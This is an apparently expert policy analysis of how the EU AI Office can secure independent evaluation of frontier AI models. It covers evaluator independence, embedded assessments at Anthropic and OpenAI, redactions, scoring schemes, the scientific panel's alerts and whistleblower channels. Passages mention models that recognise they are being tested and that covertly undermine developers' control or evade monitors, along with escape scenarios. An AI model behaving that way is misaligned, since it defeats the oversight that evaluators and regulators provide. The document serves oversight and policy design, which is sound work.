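*Managerial* independence depends on who decides which staff do the work, what they investigate and what they conclude. A charity that takes no money from a provider may still let the provider approve every member of the team. *Operational* independence depends on what the evaluator needs from the provider to do its job, such as computers, software or a desk.

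The definition doesn't include freedom to publish, though the Code protects it elsewhere. That freedom is worth checking separately, because an evaluator can reach an honest conclusion and then be unable to publish it.

An evaluator can have any of these qualities without the others. Heron's own testers know its model best and can see everything, but they work for the company. A university department with no ties to the industry would be independent but might not know how to bring out a model's hacking skills. METR, the non-profit whose estimates of AI progress appeared earlier, is one of the most experienced evaluators, yet *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it had expertise and good access,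 including an unredacted draft of an internal review. It also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions its assessment depended on, but couldn't publish the answers.

A competent evaluator must be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target, so providers have a legitimate reason to check its security. But providers could also use security as an excuse to reject a critic, which is a reason for the AI Office to set the security standard.

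### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to run their own tests and also have adequately qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. The duty applies to each systemic risk, so a provider that has had a biology specialist evaluate its model still needs someone to test for cyber offence. One organisation can cover several risks if it has the expertise.

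To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience running model evaluations and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they need. The provider must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, by the same standards that apply to its own testing teams. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission.

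A provider doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Heron's company, for example, might lower its 10% line to 8%.

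The second exception is easy to abuse. A company could offer too little time or forbid publication, then report that nobody suitable had applied. Guidance should require any provider that uses this exception to submit the terms it offered and the reasons each candidate gave for declining. The Office should also check when the search began. Suppose Heron's company wants to launch on 1 March 2027. A 20-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so the call would have to open by 4 January, and earlier still to leave time to choose a candidate, sign a contract and act on the findings.

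Measure 3.5 also requires the provider, after launch, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both if it exists. The provider must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It can look at their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can't train models on them without permission. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt from this duty too.

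The provider also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

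A six-week publication delay is reasonable for a flaw that the provider can fix. It is harder to justify for a finding that gives attackers little help, such as that the refusals work less well than the company claims. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary, so guidance should require the provider to notify the AI Office whenever it wants one. The restriction applies to publication, so it doesn't appear to stop an evaluator from telling the Office immediately.

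### Scoring the evaluators

The Code leaves "adequately qualified" fairly vague, and the AI Office is developing a scoring system to make it more precise. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October. The scores would cover qualification (expertise in the risk and skill in evaluation) and independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. They would apply to evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission appoints.

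Participants were generally positive but had questions and concerns, and they suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in its October report. It describes the report as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to score because support comes in many forms. An evaluator may refuse fees but accept free computing power, or rely on donations from people who own shares in an AI company. Management independence is also hard to score, since some control by the provider is legitimate. A provider has good reason to run background checks on people who will handle an unreleased model, but it can use its power to reject individuals to exclude the most sceptical ones.

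How the Office combines the scores may matter as much as the criteria. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 5:

| Evaluator | Expertise | Financial | Managerial | Operational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm that earns 60% of its income from the provider | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Non-profit that takes no fee, but lets the provider approve its staff and choose its tasks | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
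| University department with no ties and no experience of frontier models | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The university department gets the highest total although it can't do the work, and the testing firm scores higher than the non-profit although one client could bankrupt the firm. A minimum score on every criterion would avoid both results. If the minimum were 2, all three would fail. To pass, the testing firm would need more clients, the non-profit would need a better contract, and the department would need to hire someone who has done this work before.

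The Office has said it will develop and communicate "parts of" the system, so it may keep some of it private. It should at least publish the criteria and the minimum scores. An evaluator could game a public criterion, but the obvious way to meet a limit on income from one client is to find other clients, which is what the limit is meant to encourage.

### Evaluators inside the company

Traditionally, outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model. The model may also recognise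 that it is being tested. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluation is meant to solve this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a second workshop, in January 2027, defines it as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

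Anthropic committed to such access in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team can. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

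OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. The programme that followed in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a separate assignment:

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
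|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
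| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee. OpenAI approves the people who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more thorough assessment in early 2027.

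OpenAI's narrower assignments have some advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and six weeks on one set of tests may produce a clearer answer than six weeks of looking around the company without a set focus. But OpenAI chose the subjects, so if the most worrying evidence is in another training run, METR's report won't include it, however independent METR is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but the AI Office shouldn't count it as an independent evaluation without checking who decides what Goodfire investigates and publishes.

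### Redactions, delays and employees' statements

Even if a company can't veto an evaluator's conclusions, it can still redact the evidence for them. The best example so far is METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They finished on 29 October and published a week later, so delay wasn't a problem. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

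The redactions also showed how much a public statement can leave out. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but few outsiders would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

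Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a broader reason to worry about redactions. She thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. A financial auditor's one-page opinion is useful because accountants largely agree on how to check accounts. While methods for measuring AI risk are still in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence to decide whether they believe an evaluator's verdict.

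Some secrecy is still necessary. An evaluator's report on Heron could contain a working method for getting around its refusals, or training details that would help a rival. A reasonable compromise is for the public version to state what kind of material is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusions. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

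The AI Office should receive the evaluator's unredacted report. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee sits above management, but it still belongs to the organisation that controls the company. The Code requires a Model Report to include available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a provider could withhold the full text by signing a restrictive contract first. Guidance should call for every contract with an evaluator to permit disclosure to the Office.

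OpenAI's agreements also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was switched off for two weeks in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can report it. If the records are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep true statements out of the report when they're hard to prove.

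### Checking claims one at a time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. It warns that embedding could achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo follows this design and covers four claims:

1. Training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers' control.
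2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect it in a model's written reasoning.

This is similar to taking apart a safety case, except that the reviewer can look for evidence as well as ask for it. Some claims are harder to prove than others. One clear record of sabotage would disprove the claim about internal use, but a search that finds nothing wouldn't prove it. If Apollo read 3,000 random sessions and found no attempt, up to 0.1% of all sessions could still contain one, by the same arithmetic as for failed break-ins. In a company with a million internal sessions, that is up to 1,000 sessions. Apollo would probably do better to search the sessions most likely to contain sabotage, though the result couldn't be used to estimate how common sabotage is in the rest.

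Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the agreement. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A common format helps a small office because its staff can quickly see when one evaluator had the training data and another didn't.

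The AI Office wants proposals for the January workshop from people who have done or designed such evaluations. It points to Apollo's principles and the Forum's minimum conditions as models for a submission, and to a white paper by the research group GovAI as another example of the approach. Its questions cover three subjects:

- **Qualifications.** Do embedded evaluators need more than the July criteria? How can the Office take confidential work into account? Should there be public tiers of evaluators, and who would grade them?
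- **Access.** Which internal models, training data, usage records and incident records should evaluators see, and for how long? Who settles disputes when they want to widen the investigation?
- **Transparency.** What may evaluators publish about their findings and about the access they didn't get? On what grounds, and for how long, may a provider delay or redact?

The Office also raises rotation and cooling-off periods. On several of these questions, it could adopt the better terms from the existing agreements. Every evaluator should be able to list the requests the provider refused, as Transluce can, and to state whether redactions weaken the conclusions, as Apollo can. For delays, the 30 business days in Measure 3.5 are an obvious starting point. The Office could assess confidential work by reading the reports itself and asking former clients, without publishing the reports or the clients'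 answers.

### When the evaluator depends on the company

Credit ratings are a good test of whether it matters who pays an evaluator. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, so for a while two competent agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it. After it switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

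A credit rating analyst can favor a client without lying, by choosing whichever of two defensible ratings will keep the client. AI evaluators make many similar choices, such as how long to let a model work and whether to count a refusal as a failure. They also have less to fear from being wrong, because a capability they miss may never come to light, whereas a bond default embarrasses the agency that rated the bond highly.

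A provider can also get a favourable result from honest evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the result it likes. Suppose five evaluators each have an even chance of putting Heron in the lower tier. If the company hires all five, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one such verdict. Providers should therefore have to list every evaluator they engaged for a model, including those whose work they ended early.

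Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it evaluates. METR took no fee from Anthropic for its October assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It has plenty of other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research's policy requires anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation to step aside, and Anthropic's own test of independence rules out evaluators who hold its shares. But METR needs a company's permission to study it from the inside, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to invite METR back.

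Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

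Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. He is less convincing when he treats METR's closeness to Anthropic as a reason to expect nothing from it. A captured evaluator probably wouldn't have announced that Anthropic had hidden most of the key evidence, or that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than it could have been. But those findings didn't threaten a launch, and nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR wanted to report, a week before a major release, that the model was too dangerous to sell.

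Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would rule out most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned it at an AI company or alongside people who work at one. A large consultancy would have fewer personal ties to the company it evaluates and would depend on it for a much smaller share of its income, but it might want to sell its clients help with that company's products. It seems better to have evaluators disclose their ties, keep people with the strongest conflicts of interest off a given assignment, and have someone else check a sample of the results.

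### Pooled fees, assignment, rotation and cooling-off

The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a common pool, and another team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

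Under **pooled fees**, AI providers would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose income by upsetting one company. If outside tests of a model cost €500,000 and providers launched 20 models a year, the fund would need €10 million a year, slightly more than the total value of the AI Office's six testing contracts. The largest providers could easily afford this, and contributions could depend on turnover. But evaluators would still have a reason to please a company if it chose its own evaluator.

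**Assignment by the regulator** would deal with that. The Office could draw an evaluator at random from those that meet its minimum scores, and let the provider object for stated reasons, such as the evaluator's ties to a competitor. Random assignment would probably have done the most to prevent inflated credit ratings, since a lenient agency would have gained no extra business. In a rare speciality like testing biological risks, though, only a few evaluators might qualify, and most of them might be busy. The Code lets providers choose their evaluators, so making assignment compulsory would require at least changing the Code, and a compulsory fund would probably need legislation. The Office could begin with providers that volunteer, and treat an assigned evaluator's report as stronger evidence.

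**Rotation** helps keep evaluators from growing too close to the developer they assess. EU law generally makes banks, insurers and listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, and the partner in charge after seven. Those periods are far too long for the AI industry, where much can change in six months, but frequent changes waste knowledge. If Apollo needs a month to become familiar with OpenAI, a new team for every four-month assessment would spend a quarter of its time on orientation. Replacing one or two members each time would keep most of the knowledge and still bring in someone with no personal ties to the developer's staff.

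**Cooling-off periods** stop evaluators from using their work to win a job at the company they evaluate. In the EU, a partner who has led the audit of a large bank must wait two years before joining its senior management. The temptation is greater in AI, where a company may pay a tester several times what a non-profit can. But a two-year ban on working for any AI company would drive away many of the people evaluation organizations need to hire. A ban of about a year that covers only the company they evaluated would be easier to accept. OpenAI's agreements already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

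A fifth remedy, liability, seems premature. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, and one commenter on the US NTIA's AI accountability work thought that AI audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Liability might make evaluators more careful, but it would also push them towards narrow questions that are easy to answer, which are unlikely to be the right ones until people agree on how to measure loss-of-control risk.

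The repeated measurements in Gujarat would be the easiest part for the AI Office to copy. If it reran one in ten outside evaluations with its own private tests, every evaluator would know that the office might check their work. When comparing results, the office would have to allow for ordinary differences between teams, because a score on a hacking test is less exact than a pollution reading.

None of these remedies stops a provider from ending an evaluator's access, and the Office can't force it to keep a particular evaluator. But the Office can make ending access more awkward. Each agreement could run for a fixed period and require both the provider and the evaluator to notify the Office within five business days if access ends early or is narrowed. The evaluator would be free to give its own reasons. If the reasons look bad, the Office can use its power under Article 92 to send in experts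 whom the provider didn't choose.

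## What academics and civil society can contribute

If the AI Office needs experts whom a provider didn't choose, it can appoint them from its scientific panel, a group of 60 people who mostly work at universities. Many other outsiders also help the Office, often without being asked. Some develop methods, while others report harm or check whether the Office is doing its job. The law requires the Commission to respond to only some of them:

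| What outsiders supply | Main channels | What the Commission has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal advice | Scientific panel | Decide on an alert within two weeks, though it can decide to do nothing |
| Formal advice | Advisory Forum | Consult it on requests for standards, but otherwise only ask for advice when it wants some |
| Methods and tools | Commissioned studies, workshops, the Signatory Taskforce | Nothing |
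| Evidence of harm in use | Complaint and whistleblower tools | Examine complaints that fall within its remit |
| Scrutiny of the regulator | Open letters, requests for documents, complaints to the European Ombudsman | Answer the requests and the Ombudsman, whose recommendations aren't binding |

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Commission took applications for its scientific panel from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas, from model evaluation to measuring computing power. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

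The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of the panel's members to come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's list has 11 members from elsewhere, one below the maximum. That left room for only one more specialist from the United States or Britain, where many of the people with experience of testing frontier models work.

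Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their jobs, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

These rules seem to cover only a panel member's own contracts with providers and to allow other ties. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company. Another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads one of the Office's paid testing contracts. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it could keep Hobbhahn off questions about OpenAI and still benefit from his experience on others. That seems better than excluding people like him, since few people know how to do this work.

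Some members will also advise on rules they helped to write. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter. Three of them, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, are on the panel. They know what each measure was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than a newcomer to conclude that a measure doesn't work.

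### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90 of the Act. Suppose three members suspect, from police reports and criminal forums, that gangs are using resold Heron accounts to attack hospitals.

1. **The members prepare an alert.** They can do this at any time on their own initiative. Only the panel can issue an alert, so a hospital association with the same evidence would have to persuade members to take it up.
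2. **They identify the grounds.** The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Heron is already classified, so they rely on the first ground.
3. **They write it up.** ai-act-law.eu lists the required content: a contact point at the provider, the facts and the panel's reasons, and any other relevant information, including evidence the panel gathered itself.
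4. **The panel votes.** An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of 60.
5. **The Office decides.** It has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to act. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the alert doesn't count as complete until the evidence arrives. The Office must inform the AI Board before it takes any of these measures.

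The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so even a unanimous panel can't force it to investigate. If it does act, a panel member called a rapporteur leads a group of three who advise it. If it doesn't, the Office closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. That is strange, because ignoring a warning is the more serious decision.

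The majority may be harder to reach than it looks, because the regulation counts all 60 members, not just those who vote. If 15 were absent or stepped aside because of conflicts of interest, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%. The panel's rules of procedure can make this easier with a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects.

Getting evidence is a bigger obstacle. A rapporteur who has the support of a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but the Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people, may see the documents. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would then come from members who hadn't seen the documents. Members who start an alert themselves may not be able to make the request, because the Commission appoints the rapporteurs.

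The Office could fix much of this by letting the rapporteur write a summary for all members without a conflict of interest, and by checking that summary for confidential information within, say, five working days. It should also give the panel written reasons whenever it closes an alert. Publishing each alert immediately would be riskier, since an alert might reveal a flaw that criminals could exploit, or might damage a company over an unproven suspicion. The Office could avoid both problems by publishing a yearly count of alerts received, closed and acted on.

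The Commission's published accounts of the panel's work, up to late November 2026, mention no qualified alert or formal opinion. This doesn't show that the alert is useless, because the panel was only a few months old and the Office was already looking into the year's most serious incidents, so an alert about them would have added little.

The panel has influenced the Office informally. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models escaping human control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI improving itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, on evaluations and various risks.

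### The Advisory Forum and the scientific adviser

The panel's members serve as individual experts, whereas the Advisory Forum represents interests. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the forum has 174 members, selected from more than 700 applications across industry, academia and civil society. It also has permanent members, such as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

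The Forum covers the whole Act, so frontier models are only part of its work. It prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and it can't issue a qualified alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) notes that the Commission must consult the Forum when preparing requests for European standards. If the Commission eventually asks for standards on frontier models, that consultation could be the Forum's best chance to influence how companies assess systemic risk. The Forum must also publish an annual report on its activities, in which it can mention advice that the Commission ignored.

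The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes how the Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one for commercial members and one for non-commercial members. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works on fundamental rights at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, two subjects on which the Office may want advice.

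The lead scientific adviser works inside the AI Office. According to the job advertisement that Kroet quotes, the adviser leads the scientific approach to general-purpose models and concentrates on testing them, together with the safety unit. The Centre for Future Generations doubted in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions already had a suitable scientist on staff. The Commission chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, who researches how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

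The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, still includes Abate. The list may be out of date. If not, he would be advising the Office on how to respond to alerts he could vote on. The independence rules don't cover this because they concern ties to providers. He should at least abstain from those votes.

### Reporting harm

People outside the AI industry are often the first to see what a model does to its users or victims. The Office has three tools for reports, but none lets the general public complain that a provider has neglected its systemic-risk duties:

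| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover the systemic-risk duties? | Can the person stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a provider's own chatbot, but not about providers' duties for models under Articles 53 to 55. A patient who believes the chatbot manipulated her might therefore be able to use the tool, but a hospital that criminals attacked with Heron's help couldn't use it to complain about Heron's risk assessment.

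A company that sells scheduling software built on Heron could make that complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. But the company might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the supplier can get access to the file under its right to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it.

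The whistleblower tool is the best source of evidence about what happens inside a company. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. The Office can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025). That protection may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, so anonymity probably matters more for many of the people who know most about frontier models.

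The obvious remedy is a public inbox for evidence about systemic risk. This probably wouldn't need a new law, because the Office wouldn't have to open a case or answer every message. The main objection is that the Office could receive too many messages. A form could reduce the number by asking for the model and version, the date, the full conversation or other records, and the harm. It could also ask whether an older or weaker model did the same thing, which helps show whether the risk is systemic.

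Outside reports can show that a harm exists, but they are poor at showing how common it is. Suppose a mental-health helpline collects 60 cases in which a chatbot deepened someone's delusions. The true number could be 100 or 100,000, since most people never call a helpline. The provider has the usage records needed for a better estimate, and the Office can ask for one, which it might never have done without the helpline's report.

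### What outsiders have already supplied

The largest contribution by far is the safety chapter of the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs led its drafting for nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The outcomes of the other contributions are much harder to trace.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, together with the AI Office. Their six studies covered:

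- thresholds for training compute
- which models count as general-purpose
- when a modified model counts as a new one
- how to identify high-impact capabilities
- safety benchmarks
- how widely people use a model

According to the editors' note in Vanschoren's study on benchmarks, the experts also gave input on the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models during the public consultation. The note doesn't specify which suggestions the Commission accepted. The Commission seems to have taken a different approach to modified models. The study proposed looking at how much a model's behaviour had changed, whereas the guidelines mainly depend on whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The compute test is easier to apply, but it could miss a modification that removes a model's refusals, since this can take only a small amount of training. Vanschoren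 took the four specified risks from the third draft of the Code, so in that case the Code influenced the study.

The people involved may have mattered more than the documents. An earlier internal report for the Joint Research Centre, with José Hernández-Orallo as lead author, concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. Hernández-Orallo is now on the scientific panel.

The Office has also built a network of evaluators from research institutes, companies and public bodies. More than 70 organisations took part in a workshop in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. For a second workshop, in April 2025, the Office invited organisations to submit their own evaluations, which independent reviewers would check against draft quality criteria. The Commission credits the first workshop with shaping the network's mission,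 but doesn't connect either workshop to a particular measure in the Code. The Code's three quality standards for evaluations are a closer match to the earlier proposal by Paskov and colleagues, but these standards are common in science, so other people could have suggested them too.

Outsiders also speak to the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* summarises a meeting where the Forecasting Research Institute did so. Companies are not obliged to change their Frameworks after such a presentation.

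Academics would probably contribute more if they could see which kinds of work the Office uses. When it revises the Code or its guidelines, the Office could publish a table of perhaps 20 major suggestions, listing the source of each, the decision and a one-sentence explanation. Lobbyists might use the table to measure their success, but they already know more than most academics about what the Commission accepted.

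### Watching the regulator

Civil society groups also put pressure on the Commission itself. Applications for the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025. In April 2026, when the Commission still hadn't announced the members, about 35 organisations and researchers complained to the head of the AI Office in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Commission announced the Forum on 1 June. The letter may have helped, but the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) presented the Forum and the scientific panel together, so the Commission may have been waiting until both were ready.

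ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that, because of the delay, the Forum didn't exist while the EU negotiated the Digital Omnibus, which changed the law the Forum is supposed to advise on. ECNL, a legal centre for non-profits, coordinated the letter and now has a seat on the Forum.

In the November open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy and safety groups asked the Commission for firmer enforcement, with information requests followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Public pressure for enforcement is useful because a regulator with a small staff has an incentive to settle matters quietly, and companies can lobby it in private. But these groups can't see the companies' replies, and the Office may have good reasons, which it can't publish, for not escalating.

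### Access for researchers

Academics can scrutinise online platforms much more easily than AI models. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a researcher can apply to a national authority for data from a very large platform or search engine to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the authority approves, the platform has to provide the data. The platform can ask the authority to change the request within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The authority then decides whether to make the change.

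The DSA also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers study public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research.

The AI Act gives ordinary researchers no such right. A university team can buy access to Heron like any customer, but the company can close the team's account when the tests start to look like attacks. The Code offers free access to an "adequate" number of independent evaluators, but the providers select them, and a critic whom every provider turns down has no authority to appeal to.

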